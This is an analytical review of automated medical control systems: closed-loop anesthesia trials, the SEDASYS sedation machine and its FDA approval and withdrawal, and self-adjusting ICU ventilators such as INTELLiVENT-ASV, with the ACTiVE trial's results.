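For safety, the drug controller could not raise the target concentration of propofol above 3 µg/mL or that of remifentanil above 8 ng/mL. To keep the BIS between 40 and 60, anesthesiologists overrode the propofol limit in 9 of the 45 closed-loop patients and the remifentanil limit in 13. There were 22 overrides in about 205 hours of anesthesia, or about one every nine hours. Joosten and colleagues add that no patient needed more than one, which taken literally means that 22 patients, almost half the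 group, needed an override. If they meant one for each drug, the number could be as low as 13.

These anesthesiologists intervened because the controller had reached its limit before it reached its target, and they allowed it to give more. The controller had not malfunctioned. If clinicians have to lift a fixed limit in at least 29% of patients, the limit is either too low or is working as a checkpoint that makes someone look at the patient before the dose rises further. Joosten and colleagues don't report whether anyone considered lifting a limit and decided against it, which would help show which explanation is right.

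The three anesthesiologists who managed the closed-loop patients were investigators in the trial and the department's experts on the system. Staff who know the system less well might override it more often or fail to notice that it has reached a limit.

Other researchers report much less:

| Study | What anesthesiologists could do | What the researchers reported |
|---|---|---|
| CONCERT-CL | Give drugs by hand or switch to manual infusion | No count of either |
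| ACTIVA | Change the balance of the two drugs | Balance fixed for the study; no count of overrides or exits |
| 2006 trial | Adjust remifentanil by hand | Closed loop worked in all 83 patients; no override count in the abstract |

Neither the CONCERT-CL paper nor the ACTIVA letter reports the number of target changes. Schiavo and colleagues state that the system controlled anesthesia automatically from induction through the rest of the operation in all 139 patients. This suggests few, if any, exits from automatic control, but someone may still have changed a setting or given an extra dose.

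The CONCERT-CL analysis also excluded five of the 180 patients, for reasons that included interference with the BIS and mistakes in operating the system. Excluding them can hardly have changed the average BIS, but it matters more for studying overrides, because anesthesiologists are most likely to take over in cases like these.

Researchers more often count adjustments. These are the CONCERT-CL figures:

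| Changes per hour | Closed loop | Manual propofol |
|---|---|---|
| Propofol target concentration | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| Remifentanil target concentration, by hand in both groups | 2.6 | 3.6 |

The controller adjusted the propofol about every two minutes, compared with every nine for the anesthesiologists. If the controller made all the propofol changes in its own group, the anesthesiologists in that group made 2.6 changes an hour by hand, compared with 10.5 in the other group. Over a 200-minute operation, that is about 9 changes instead of 35. Both groups used an automatic loop for the muscle relaxant, so a fully manual anesthetic would have required even more changes by hand.

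The remaining changes were to the opioid. The pattern was the same in the trial in preschool children, with more frequent changes to propofol and fewer to remifentanil. Joosten and colleagues also found that their controllers adjusted both drugs and the ventilator more often than clinicians did.

Fewer manual changes mean less repetitive work, but they are a poor measure of overall workload. An anesthesiologist who no longer adjusts doses by hand still has to watch the patient and the controller, which may be harder to do well when there is less to act on. In the CONCERT-CL paper, Liu and colleagues insist that an anesthesiologist must be present throughout and remains responsible for the patient's safety. In their view, the closed loop frees attention for other parts of the patient's care and does not justify fewer staff.

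### Judging a controller by the variable it controls

The main objection to these trials is that the BIS is both the controller's input and the measure of its success. Suppose muscle activity in the face raises the BIS from 50 to 65 while the patient remains deeply asleep. The controller gives propofol until the BIS returns to 50, which quickly brings it back into range. An anesthesiologist who recognizes the interference makes the better decision by leaving the dose alone, but gets a worse result on the trial's measure because the BIS stays out of range for those minutes.

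The useful evidence on this objection comes from outcomes that the controller doesn't measure. More trials that measure only the BIS can't resolve it, however large they are.

Recovery time is one of them. A patient who has received too much propofol should wake later, and patients in the closed-loop groups woke sooner, which suggests that the lower share of deep anesthesia was at least partly real. But the difference was only a minute or two on average, and there was no clear benefit in CONCERT-CL.

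Blood pressure and heart rate also bear on the objection. If controllers often responded to interference with extra propofol, blood pressure should fall out of range more often. *Hemodynamic stability of closed loop anesthesia systems*, a meta-analysis of 20 studies with 1,402 participants, found the opposite:

| Share of time under control | Closed loop | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 90.9% | 86.6% |
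| Mean arterial pressure | 88.2% | 85.1% |

The studies measured these outcomes in very different ways, so the exact size of the differences is unreliable. The results are still evidence against the worst version of the objection, that the controller improves its score at the patient's expense. The 2026 meta-analysis adds weaker evidence against it, since patients on closed loops didn't need blood pressure drugs more often.

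Even if the BIS reflects the patient's true state, less time below 40 benefits the patient only if deep anesthesia does harm. According to Eichhorn, the 2026 meta-analysis concluded that closed-loop control has "a superior safety profile", but the evidence for this is mostly time spent below a BIS threshold. Joosten and colleagues cite earlier research in which avoiding very deep anesthesia reduced cognitive impairment three months after surgery. They also acknowledge a large trial, ENGAGES, that cast doubt on whether guiding anesthesia by brain monitoring prevents delirium, a state of acute confusion. Trials that test patients' thinking are therefore needed to determine whether better control of the BIS protects the brain.

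### Cognition after surgery

Some older patients have worse memory or attention after an operation. Joosten and colleagues tested whether their three closed-loop systems would reduce this decline, which they measured with the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a 30-point screening test. They designed the trial to detect a difference of 2.2 points.

Joosten and colleagues found a 1-point difference between manual care and the closed loops, both a week after surgery and at three months. At one week, the median change in score was −1 with manual care and 0 with the closed loops (95% confidence interval for the difference 0 to 3, P = 0.033). More detailed tests of memory and self-control showed no difference between the groups at either time, and neither did questionnaires about recovery and quality of life. The researchers concede that a 1-point change would probably not be noticeable in daily life.

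The result also depends on the method of analysis. When the researchers adjusted for each patient's score before surgery, the difference was 0.7 points at one week (−0.2 to 1.6) and 1.1 points at three months (0 to 2.2), and neither was statistically significant. They ran this analysis after seeing the data, which normally counts against a result. But it deserves at least as much weight as the original analysis, because adjusting for the starting score is the standard way to keep chance differences between groups from being mistaken for an effect of treatment.

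Even if the difference was real, automation might not have caused it. Every closed-loop patient had a catheter in an artery and continuous monitoring of blood flow, while anesthesiologists chose the monitoring in the manual group. The median volume of colloid (a fluid containing large molecules that stay in the bloodstream longer) was 700 mL in the closed-loop group and zero in the manual group. Different anesthesiologists also treated the two groups. Joosten and colleagues accept that the trial can't separate the effects of the three loops. They found that patients who spent longer with a BIS below 40 tended to lose more points, but the correlation (r = 0.22) accounts for only about 5% of the variation between patients.

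*Postoperative Neurocognitive Disorders After Closed-Loop Versus Manual Target Controlled-Infusion* (Mahr, Bouhake and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger and simpler test, in which only propofol and remifentanil were automated. It compared 143 patients on the closed loop with 61 whose anesthesiologists adjusted the same drugs by hand. All were over 50 and having major non-cardiac surgery. Both groups had a BIS target of 40 to 60.

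Median time in range was 84% with closed-loop control and 74% with manual control, and the closed-loop group received less propofol. Within 72 hours of surgery, 13% of the closed-loop group and 16% of the manual group had a cognitive disorder, which Mahr and colleagues defined as a fall of more than 20% on at least three test scores. The relative risk was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.57), so the data are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or a substantial increase in risk.

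The two trials conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both results point toward a small benefit, and neither is statistically significant once the first is adjusted for starting scores. Differences in design could explain the remaining conflict. Joosten and colleagues looked for small average changes, while Mahr and colleagues counted only marked declines, which requires many more patients to detect a difference. If the true rates were the 13% and 16% that Mahr and colleagues observed, a trial would need roughly 1,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Mahr and colleagues also tested patients earlier, when pain and drugs may still affect performance, and did not automate fluids or ventilation.

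The larger trial is the better test of whether controlling the BIS protects cognition, because treatment differed mainly in whether a clinician or the closed-loop system adjusted the drugs. It offers no clear support for a protective effect, but it was too small to rule one out.

The research also comes from a fairly small group of researchers. Ngai Liu led the 2006 trial, co-authored both cognition trials, and co-founded MedSteer, a company that holds patents on drug delivery guided by brain activity. Two of his co-authors on the Brussels trial own part of the company that developed its fluid controller. These interests don't invalidate the results, but the results would be more convincing if groups with no stake in the systems confirmed them.

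### Awareness and death

No patient in the Brussels trial was aware during surgery, and one patient in each group died within 30 days. Only 45 patients were on the closed loops, so these results are weak evidence about safety. Joosten and colleagues say the trial was too small to detect differences in complications or deaths.

Even when pooled, the trials are too small to rule out rare harms. If about half of the 1,898 patients in the 2026 meta-analysis had closed-loop anesthesia, that is around 950 people. Even if none of them had been aware during anesthesia, the true rate of awareness could be as high as 1 in 300. If awareness affects 1 patient in 1,000 under manual control and a faulty controller doubled that rate, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Deaths caused by the anesthetic itself are even rarer in healthy patients,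 so detecting a difference in those would take more patients.

The patients in these trials were among the least likely to be harmed. CONCERT-CL enrolled only people aged 18 to 65 who were healthy or had mild disease. ACTIVA's patients were having planned plastic surgery, and the Brussels trial excluded people with life-threatening illness, irregular heart rhythms or marked cognitive impairment. Frail and unstable patients have the narrowest margin between too much anesthetic and too little, and their anesthesiologists would probably need to override a controller more often.

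## SEDASYS, a sedation machine for use without an anesthesiologist

The closed-loop anesthesia systems described so far are meant to be used with an anesthesiologist in the room. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a Johnson & Johnson company, designed SEDASYS so that a doctor and a nurse without an anesthesiologist's training could give propofol themselves. The software could reduce or stop the propofol, but only the staff could increase it.

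Ethicon intended the machine for colonoscopy and upper endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the mouth into the stomach. Patients need sedation for these procedures but should still respond to a voice or a gentle shake. Propofol suits short procedures because it wears off within minutes. But too much can stop a patient's breathing, and under its US label only people trained in general anesthesia should give it. Teams without such a person usually gave midazolam, a sedative, with an opioid, which took patients longer to recover from. Pambianco, Whitten and colleagues (2008), in *An assessment of computer-assisted personalized sedation*, hoped that easier access to propofol would help shorten waits for colonoscopy, which could reach three to six months.

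### One procedure, step by step

FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), the public file on the machine's approval, describes how it worked:

1. A nurse attaches monitors for blood oxygen, exhaled carbon dioxide, heart rhythm and blood pressure, and gives the patient a handset.
2. A team member enters a propofol rate, at first no more than 75 µg per kilogram a minute. For a patient who weighs 80 kg, that is 6 mg a minute. The software calculates a loading dose, delivers it over three minutes and then continues at the entered rate.
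3. The machine prompts the patient with a sound and a vibration, and the patient presses a button on the handset. The software uses these responses to limit how far staff can raise the rate.
4. If sedation is too light, staff can raise the rate, with at least three minutes between increases. They can also press a button for an extra dose of 0.25 mg per kilogram, with at least 90 seconds between doses.
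5. If blood oxygen saturation falls to 92% or breathing slows, a yellow alarm sounds and the machine pauses the propofol. It restarts at a lower rate when the problem clears.
6. If oxygen falls further or breathing stops, a red alarm sounds and the machine stops the propofol until a clinician restarts it.

The machine also controlled oxygen, which it could increase by itself. It normally gave 2 liters a minute, and raised this to 8 when the patient's oxygen saturation fell below 96% and to 12 at 88% or less. It gave propofol only when oxygen was available.

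SEDASYS sounded an alarm for low blood pressure but did not change the propofol dose. FDA explains that the cause might be a fainting reflex, and that reducing propofol may be the wrong treatment for it. The software therefore adjusted the dose only in response to signs closely tied to oversedation and left the response to other signs to the clinician.

### Why the machine could not raise the dose

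Pambianco and colleagues state that SEDASYS "cannot initiate an increase in infusion rate or any additional dosing of propofol". Consistent with this, every automatic change to a running infusion described in the approval file is a reduction, a pause or a stop. The closest to an exception is the restart after a yellow alarm, which raises the flow from zero but to a lower rate than before. FDA's *Product Classification* describes the machine's software as a negative feedback control system, but unlike the controllers that follow the bispectral index, it had no target depth and could only reduce or stop the infusion at the rate a person had chosen.

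This asymmetry limits the harm a faulty measurement can do. If the oxygen probe slips off a finger and the reading drops, the machine pauses the propofol. The patient becomes uncomfortable and complains, and the nurse fixes the probe. A controller that could also raise the dose might give more propofol in response to interference, as a loop guided by the bispectral index can. A team without an anesthesiologist's skills might then have to rescue a patient who had stopped breathing.

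The rule works because too little sedation is fairly safe in a patient who can move and speak. During surgery under a muscle relaxant, the same rule could leave a patient awake and unable to tell anyone. The first insulin pumps to automate any part of delivery could likewise stop insulin on their own but not increase it.

The protection did not cover doses that staff started. An extra dose for the 80 kg patient is 20 mg, more than the infusion delivers in three minutes at the highest starting rate. Staff who gave one every 90 seconds would add over 13 mg a minute to the infusion. FDA notes that staff could still give an extra dose when the patient had low oxygen, had paused breathing or was unresponsive, although the machine warned them during an alarm for low oxygen or stopped breathing. Blocking the dose would have been safer when the alarm was genuine. But the tube that samples the patient's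 breath can slip and cause a false alarm, and a block would then have kept staff from treating a patient in pain.

### The trial of 1,000 patients

The main trial ran from March to October 2007 at eight sites. Researchers randomly assigned 496 patients to SEDASYS and 504 to their site's usual sedation, midazolam with an opioid. In both groups, a nurse without general anesthesia training gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction, and everyone knew which treatment the patient was getting. The figures below come from the approval file.

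| | SEDASYS | Midazolam and opioid |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen below 90% for over 15 seconds, colonoscopy | 5% | 15% |
| Oxygen below 90% for over 15 seconds, upper endoscopy | 12% | 17% |
| No breathing for over 30 seconds, both procedures | 36% | 35% |
| Sedation deeper than intended, both procedures | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Average recovery time, colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Doctors' satisfaction out of 100, colonoscopy | 92 | 76 |

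The main outcome was a score that combined how often, how far and how long oxygen saturation fell. In colonoscopy patients, the score averaged 17.8 with SEDASYS and 98.8 with the usual drugs (P = 0.004). In upper endoscopy patients, the averages were 38.6 and 60.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

Two sites had about a fifth of the colonoscopy patients in the comparison group but accounted for roughly 80% of that group's total score. The advantage in colonoscopy remained statistically significant when FDA excluded both sites, but the average across all sites exaggerates the benefit a typical clinic could expect.

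The benefit may also have come more from the oxygen than from the control of propofol. Patients stopped breathing about equally often in the two groups. SEDASYS gave more oxygen when saturation fell, whereas the protocol guaranteed the comparison group only 2 liters a minute. Extra oxygen delays the fall in saturation when someone stops breathing, so a device that adjusted only the oxygen might have achieved part of the benefit.

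Staff reported 34 adverse events with SEDASYS and 48 with the usual drugs, but these counts are less reliable than the monitor readings. Monitors recorded low oxygen in 35 SEDASYS patients, and staff reported it as an adverse event in 1. In the comparison group, the numbers were 80 and 28. The longest episodes were in the comparison group, which may explain some of the gap, but knowing which treatment a patient received could also have influenced what staff reported. None of the 496 SEDASYS patients had a serious adverse event, which is still compatible with a true rate as high as about 1 in 165.

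Depth of sedation was the main concern. Twelve SEDASYS patients and five comparison patients became more deeply sedated than intended. If the two treatments carried the same risk, a gap that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011), a notice about the manufacturer's appeal, reports that five SEDASYS patients and one comparison patient reached general anesthesia. Most patients were lightly sedated, and average depth was almost the same in both groups.

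Staff often intervened to deepen sedation because the machine could not respond to discomfort. They gave at least one extra dose in 267 of 347 colonoscopies (77%), and these doses made up 27% of the propofol. The approval file does not give a total for how often staff responded to sedation that was too deep, for example by lifting a patient's chin to open the airway. The later study *Nurse-Administered Propofol Continuous Infusion Sedation* reports eight cases in which patients on computer-assisted sedation needed ventilation through a mask.

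### Refusal, approval and withdrawal

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 25, 2008 | Ethicon applies for FDA approval |
| May 28, 2009 | An advisory panel votes 8–2 for approval with conditions |
| February 26, 2010 | FDA tells Ethicon that the application is not approvable |
| May 2010 | Europe and Canada approve the machine |
| October 26, 2010 | FDA formally denies approval |
| Late 2011 | Ethicon withdraws its appeal and FDA reopens the application |
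| May 3, 2013 | FDA approves the machine with restrictions |
| March 2016 | Ethicon announces that it is leaving the business |

The agreement that ended the appeal appears in Becker's ASC's *Ethicon Endo-Surgery Reaches Settlement With FDA Over Propofol Device*.

FDA considered the cases of deep sedation a serious warning because the people using the machine would not know how to manage general anesthesia. Ethicon replied that the five episodes of general anesthesia were brief and that none of those patients stopped breathing or had low oxygen.

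FDA and Ethicon also disagreed about the comparison group. FDA wanted to compare SEDASYS with propofol given by people trained in general anesthesia, as the drug's label requires. Ethicon had compared it with midazolam and an opioid, and argued that this was appropriate because SEDASYS would replace those drugs. It also complained that FDA had asked for the propofol comparison only after refusing approval, according to Becker's ASC's *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative*. Ethicon's comparison was right for patients who would otherwise have received midazolam, but it could not answer FDA's question, which was whether the machine made up for the absence of someone trained in general anesthesia. A trial of similar size with FDA's comparison group would probably not have answered it either, since failed rescues are rare.

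The 2013 approval rested on the same trial. What changed was the set of requirements for the people around the machine:

- Patients had to be adults who were healthy or had only mild disease. The panel had wanted an upper age limit of 70, but FDA and Ethicon agreed to restrict use by health instead.
- The person giving sedation had to complete training in propofol's effects on breathing and circulation, and could not help with the procedure itself.
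- An anesthesia professional had to be on site and available to respond to an emergency.

Ethicon also had to run two studies to determine whether FDA could lift the last requirement. One was to follow 866 patients and check that staff responded to every alarm. A single confirmed failure would keep the requirement in place. The other was to enroll 7,430 patients and show that anesthesia professionals had to rescue no more than 1 in 1,000. FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists both as terminated.

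### Anesthesiologists, gastroenterologists and the manufacturer

The American Society of Anesthesiologists opposed approval and welcomed the 2010 refusal. Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* lists the society's concerns, including a lack of safety data, limited monitoring and the machine's inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness. The last objection was sound, because the machine could stop propofol but could not open a patient's airway. Anesthesiologists also stood to lose work, but that doesn't make the objection wrong. After the approval, the society issued guidance for facilities that adopted the machine, according to Becker's ASC's *ASA Releases Guidance on Sedation Using SEDASYS System*.

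Gastroenterologists who worked on the machine wanted faster recovery and more procedures a day. Pambianco was a consultant for Ethicon, which paid for the early study. A position statement summarized by Becker's ASC described giving propofol for endoscopy as a skill that doctors and nurses outside anesthesiology could learn through simulation and supervised practice. Nurses' authority to use SEDASYS depended on their state's rules, according to *SEDASYS' Impact on GI Nursing*, an article from the gastroenterology nurses' society SGNA.

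In its announcement, *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013), the manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, claimed that the machine "reduces risks associated with oversedation". FDA's file listed more frequent oversedation as the machine's main risk. The trial partly supports both descriptions, because fewer SEDASYS patients had low oxygen but more became too deeply sedated, which the announcement did not mention.

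### Why it failed

Ethicon said it was leaving the business to invest in products with more growth, according to Outpatient Surgery's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*. The decision came less than a year into a limited rollout (Gapinski, 2016). Gizmodo Australia reported that four hospitals were using the machine in mid-2015. Citeline's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine* had put the machine's potential US market at 15 million procedures.

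Weak sales are the best-documented immediate cause of J&J's decision to drop Sedasys. MIT Technology Review's *Automated Anesthesiologist Suffers a Painful Defeat* (2016) reports them, as does Becker's ASC's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system*, which cites a company insider. They don't explain why hospitals didn't buy the machine.

FDA's restrictions are the most convincing explanation for the machine's slow sales. Its selling point was sedation without an anesthesiologist, but FDA still required an anesthesia professional on site. Clinics without one couldn't use the machine, and the rest could have that person give the propofol instead. Slow sales probably also delayed studies that might have led FDA to lift the requirement. This explanation is an inference from the rules and isn't supported by any survey of hospitals that considered buying the machine.

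Doctors and nurses both resisted SEDASYS, as MIT Technology Review describes, but it is harder to show how much their opposition mattered. The advisory panel voted for approval after hearing the anesthesiologists' objections, and FDA based its refusal on cases of deep sedation in the trial. The opposition may have hurt SEDASYS mostly by encouraging the restrictions.

The evidence that sedation was too light is mixed. In the early study by Pambianco and colleagues, 29 of 48 patients remembered much or all of the procedure, and one patient left the main trial because of a high tolerance to propofol. Yet doctors in the main trial greatly preferred SEDASYS to midazolam, and patients rated the two about equally. SEDASYS may have been less satisfactory at hospitals where anesthesiologists already gave propofol, because an anesthesiologist can sedate a patient more deeply. The main trial did not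 compare SEDASYS with propofol given by an anesthesiologist.

Of the explanations for the withdrawal, cost has the least direct evidence. Becker's ASC reports that people at first expected the machine to save money, but a requirement to keep anesthesia staff available would have reduced any saving. Ethicon also recalled the machine in May 2015 because unapproved disinfectants damaged the plastic of its control unit (*ICIJ's Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*), but no evidence links the recall to the withdrawal.

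### Propofol sedation after SEDASYS

Demand for propofol sedation without an anesthesiologist outlasted the machine. *Nurse-Administered Propofol Continuous Infusion Sedation* reports how, from December 2016, researchers adapted the SEDASYS protocol for nurses to follow themselves. Four patients needed mask ventilation with nurse-administered sedation, compared with eight on computer-assisted sedation and three on midazolam and fentanyl, and the researchers considered the complication rates similar. The patients were low-risk, and the study could have missed rare harms. Still, the result suggests that much of the benefit came from the drug, the dosing protocol and the training, all of which a clinic could keep without the automation.

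Some hospitals in Japan also rely on trained staff to give sedation without an anesthesiologist. *Feasibility and Safety Profile of Non‐anesthesiologist‐administered Propofol During Colorectal Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* describes one where gastroenterologists must complete a course taught by an anesthesiologist before giving propofol. A doctor and a nurse manage the sedation and take no part in the procedure itself.

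ENDOANGEL, a newer system, has a different task from SEDASYS. It supports the quality of anesthesia during endoscopy. In the randomized trial *Evaluating the effect of an artificial intelligence system*, patients in the computer-supported group woke sooner and had fewer adverse events.

As of October 2026, no successor to SEDASYS has clearly reached routine practice, although one used in only a few hospitals or countries could easily go unnoticed. FDA now lists the SEDASYS approval under a different company, Scott Laboratories, but that does not mean anyone is selling the machine.

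## Ventilators that adjust their own settings

Unlike SEDASYS, automated ventilators in intensive care can both increase and reduce treatment. Some automate a single setting, while others can adjust almost every setting from the start of ventilation until a clinician removes the breathing tube. In the largest trial of one of the second kind, patients did not come off the ventilator sooner.

### What clinicians normally set

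A clinician who sets a ventilator manually chooses the size of each breath, the number of breaths per minute, the pressure, the oxygen content of the gas and the end-expiratory pressure.

Breath size times rate gives the minute volume, which determines how much carbon dioxide leaves the body. For example, 14 breaths of 500 mL make 7 liters a minute. Part of each breath, called dead space, only fills the airways and exchanges no gas, so many small breaths remove less carbon dioxide than fewer large ones with the same minute volume. Depending on the mode, the clinician sets either the volume or the pressure of each breath, and the other depends on how stiff the lungs are.

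Positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP) is the pressure that remains in the lungs after the patient breathes out. It helps keep the small air sacs open. PEEP and the oxygen content of the gas are the main controls for blood oxygen.

Breaths that are too large can injure the lungs. *Advanced modes of mechanical ventilation and optimal targeting schemes* (van der Staay and Chatburn, 2018) cites a trial from 2000 in patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a condition in which inflamed lungs fill with fluid and stiffen. Fewer patients died with breaths of 6.2 mL per kilogram of predicted body weight than with 11.8. Predicted weight is based on height and sex, because a heavier person of the same height doesn't have larger lungs.

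The case for automating ventilators rests on how hard it is for staff to keep every setting right. Botta, Tsonas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation on duration and quality* that critically ill patients' conditions change too quickly for staff to keep up, so settings are often poor.

### Three designs, from one setting to nearly all

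| Design | What it measures | What it adjusts | What the clinician still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic oxygen control | Blood oxygen saturation | Oxygen content | Target and all other settings |
| SmartCare | Breathing rate, breath size, exhaled carbon dioxide | Pressure support | Oxygen, PEEP, when to remove the tube |
| INTELLiVENT-ASV | All of the above, plus how fast the lungs empty | Minute volume, rate, breath size, oxygen, PEEP | Targets, limits, when to remove the tube |

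Automatic oxygen control gives more oxygen when saturation falls below the target range and less when it rises above it. It is especially useful for preterm infants, whose saturation can swing many times an hour. Too much oxygen can damage their developing eyes, and too little can be fatal. A nurse who looks after several infants can't respond to every swing. Short trials have generally found that automatic control keeps infants in the target range more of the time than manual control does. But saturation is the variable being controlled, so the objection to judging anesthesia loops by the bispectral index applies here too. Rates of eye disease, lung disease and death would be better evidence of benefit.

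Dräger's SmartCare automates weaning, the gradual withdrawal of ventilator support. It works with pressure support, in which the patient starts each breath and the ventilator adds pressure to make it easier. Every few minutes the software checks whether the patient is breathing comfortably and raises or lowers the pressure as needed. Once the pressure is low enough, it tests whether the patient can manage at that level. If so, it displays a message that the patient may be ready to come off the ventilator, and a clinician decides whether to act on it.

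### How adaptive support ventilation chooses a breath

INTELLiVENT-ASV builds on an older mode, adaptive support ventilation (ASV), from the Swiss manufacturer Hamilton Medical. In ASV, the clinician sets the minute volume, and the software chooses the rate and breath size that deliver it.

The rule comes from research on natural breathing. In 1950, physiologists proposed that the brain picks the breathing rate that takes the least effort. With small breaths, much of the effort goes into moving gas in and out of the dead space. With large breaths, it goes into stretching the lungs. Van der Staay and Chatburn give the formula for the rate between these extremes:

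f = (−1 + √(1 + 4π² · RC · A / D)) / (2π² · RC)

f is the rate in breaths per second and D is the dead space. A is the volume of gas that reaches the air sacs each second, which is the minute volume minus the dead space of every breath. RC is the time constant, which describes how slowly the lungs empty, in seconds. The ventilator measures it at each breath.

Take a patient with a predicted weight of 70 kg and normal lungs:

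1. The clinician sets the minute volume to 100%. Hamilton Medical's *ASV Quick Guide* (2024) defines this for adults as 0.1 liters per kilogram, which gives 7 liters a minute.
2. At 2.2 mL per kilogram, the dead space is 154 mL.
3. The ventilator measures a time constant of 0.6 seconds.
4. A depends on the rate, so the calculation has to start from a guess. A guess of 15 breaths a minute gives 13.2, which in turn gives 13.7, and the result settles at 13.6.
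5. Dividing 7 liters by 13.6 gives breaths of about 515 mL.

With the same minute volume, the formula gives different breaths for different lungs:

| Lungs | Time constant | Breaths a minute | Breath size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiff, as in ARDS | 0.3 seconds | 16.2 | 431 mL (6.2 mL/kg) |
| Normal | 0.6 seconds | 13.6 | 515 mL (7.4 mL/kg) |
| Obstructed, as in severe asthma | 1.2 seconds | 10.9 | 640 mL (9.1 mL/kg) |

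Obstructed lungs need time to empty, so slow, large breaths suit them. The commercial software adds further rules, so its settings won't match these figures exactly.

The formula minimizes the patient's effort and was not designed to minimize lung injury. Van der Staay and Chatburn point out that its use in ventilators dates from a 1991 patent, almost a decade before researchers focused on the dangers of large breaths. They show that a rule minimizing the power spent stretching the lungs would always choose breaths of twice the dead space. Under that rule, the patient above would get about 23 breaths a minute of 308 mL each. *Adaptive mechanical ventilation with automated minimization of mechanical power* notes that ASV can choose larger breaths than current lung-protective advice recommends, especially in patients whose lungs stretch easily. The manufacturer chose between comfort and protection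 when it picked the formula, and a clinician can only limit the effects of that choice.

Several limits apply whatever the formula gives. Hamilton Medical's guide lists these for adults:

- The smallest breath is 4.4 mL per kilogram, or 308 mL for this patient.
- The lowest rate is 5 breaths a minute. The highest leaves time for the lungs to empty and, for this patient, is about 23.
- The highest pressure is 10 cmH2O (centimeters of water) below the high-pressure alarm limit.
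- The high-volume alarm limit also restricts the size of each breath.

With the last two, alarm limits also restrict what the controller can do. If a clinician raises the pressure alarm from 40 to 45 cmH2O to stop it sounding, the ventilator may also use up to 35 cmH2O instead of 30.

### The loops for carbon dioxide and oxygen

With INTELLiVENT-ASV, the software also chooses the minute volume and can set oxygen and PEEP. The clinician enters the patient's sex and height and selects ARDS, brain injury or chronic hypercapnia (long-standing high carbon dioxide) if any applies. These selections change the targets. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a summary of the main trial of this mode, gives a usual saturation target of 92 to 96%, compared with 88 to 94% in ARDS and 95 to 99% after brain injury. The clinician can adjust the targets further.

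Hamilton Medical's *Operator's Manual INTELLiVENT-ASV* (2024) describes a carbon dioxide loop whose input depends on whether the patient is breathing. If the patient makes no effort, the loop follows exhaled carbon dioxide. If that reading is too high and the controller raises the minute volume from 100% to 120%, the patient in the example would need 8.4 liters a minute, and the ASV formula would give about 15.5 breaths of 543 mL.

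After five consecutive breaths that the patient starts, the loop follows the patient's breathing rate instead, provided that carbon dioxide isn't too high. When the minute volume is 100%, the acceptable range is 2 to 10 breaths a minute above the rate ASV would choose, so 16 to 24 if ASV would choose 14. The ventilator gives more support if the patient breathes faster than this, which suggests tiring, and less if the patient breathes more slowly, which suggests too much support. The loop goes back to following carbon dioxide if the reading rises more than a few points above its limit. After a brain injury, it always follows carbon dioxide.

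The oxygenation loop adjusts oxygen and PEEP according to blood oxygen saturation. If saturation falls into an emergency zone, the ventilator gives 100% oxygen and sounds an alarm. A controller that keeps adding oxygen can hide a patient's decline because saturation stays on target. Clinicians can therefore set an alarm for when the delivered oxygen passes a chosen level.

The clinician can switch minute volume, oxygen and PEEP between automatic and manual separately:

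| Control | Range under automatic control | When only manual control is available |
|---|---|---|
| Minute volume | 70–200% | Carbon dioxide sensor not enabled |
| Oxygen | 21–100% | Saturation sensor not enabled |
| PEEP | 5–24 cmH2O | Saturation sensor not enabled; brain injury; chronic hypercapnia without ARDS |

Clinicians can narrow the ranges for oxygen and PEEP. *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, a trial protocol, limits PEEP to 12 cmH2O and keeps oxygen at 30% or more.

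A separate function, Quick Wean, gradually reduces support. It can also run spontaneous breathing trials, in which the patient breathes with minimal help for about half an hour. By default, these trials start only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. If the patient struggles, the ventilator restores the earlier support. Clinicians can turn off the trials while leaving the rest of the automation on.

If the carbon dioxide signal is unreliable for more than 30 seconds, the ventilator sounds an alarm and keeps minute volume at its last level, or raises it to 100% if it was lower. Breathing support continues, which gives staff time to fix the sensor. Automatic control resumes when the signal returns.

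Exhaled carbon dioxide is normally 2 to 5 mmHg below the level in arterial blood, but the ventilator can't detect when lung disease widens the gap. Hamilton Medical tells staff to compare the reading with a blood sample and shift the target if necessary.

### The ACTiVE trial

The main evidence on whether INTELLiVENT-ASV helps patients comes from the ACTiVE trial, which Sinnige and colleagues reported in *JAMA* as *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026). Between October 2020 and June 2025, seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland enrolled adults who had been on a ventilator in the unit for less than an hour and would probably need one for at least a day.

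Because they had so little time, researchers randomized patients first and asked for written consent afterward, within 72 hours. They had to exclude patients without consent, so they analyzed only 1,201 of the 1,514 they randomized. Of these, 602 received INTELLiVENT-ASV and 599 received conventional ventilation. Losing a fifth of the patients after randomization could bias the results, for instance if families of patients who died early were harder to reach. But a large bias is unlikely because the losses were almost equal, at 19.9% with the closed loop and 21.4% without it.

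The main outcome was ventilator-free days, the number of days out of 28 that a patient was alive and off the ventilator. Patients who died scored zero.

| | INTELLiVENT-ASV | Conventional ventilation |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator-free days (median) | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Days on the ventilator, survivors | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Deaths within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Severe hypoxemia (very low blood oxygen) | 16.0% | 21.1% |
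| Rescue treatment | 14.4% | 20.3% |

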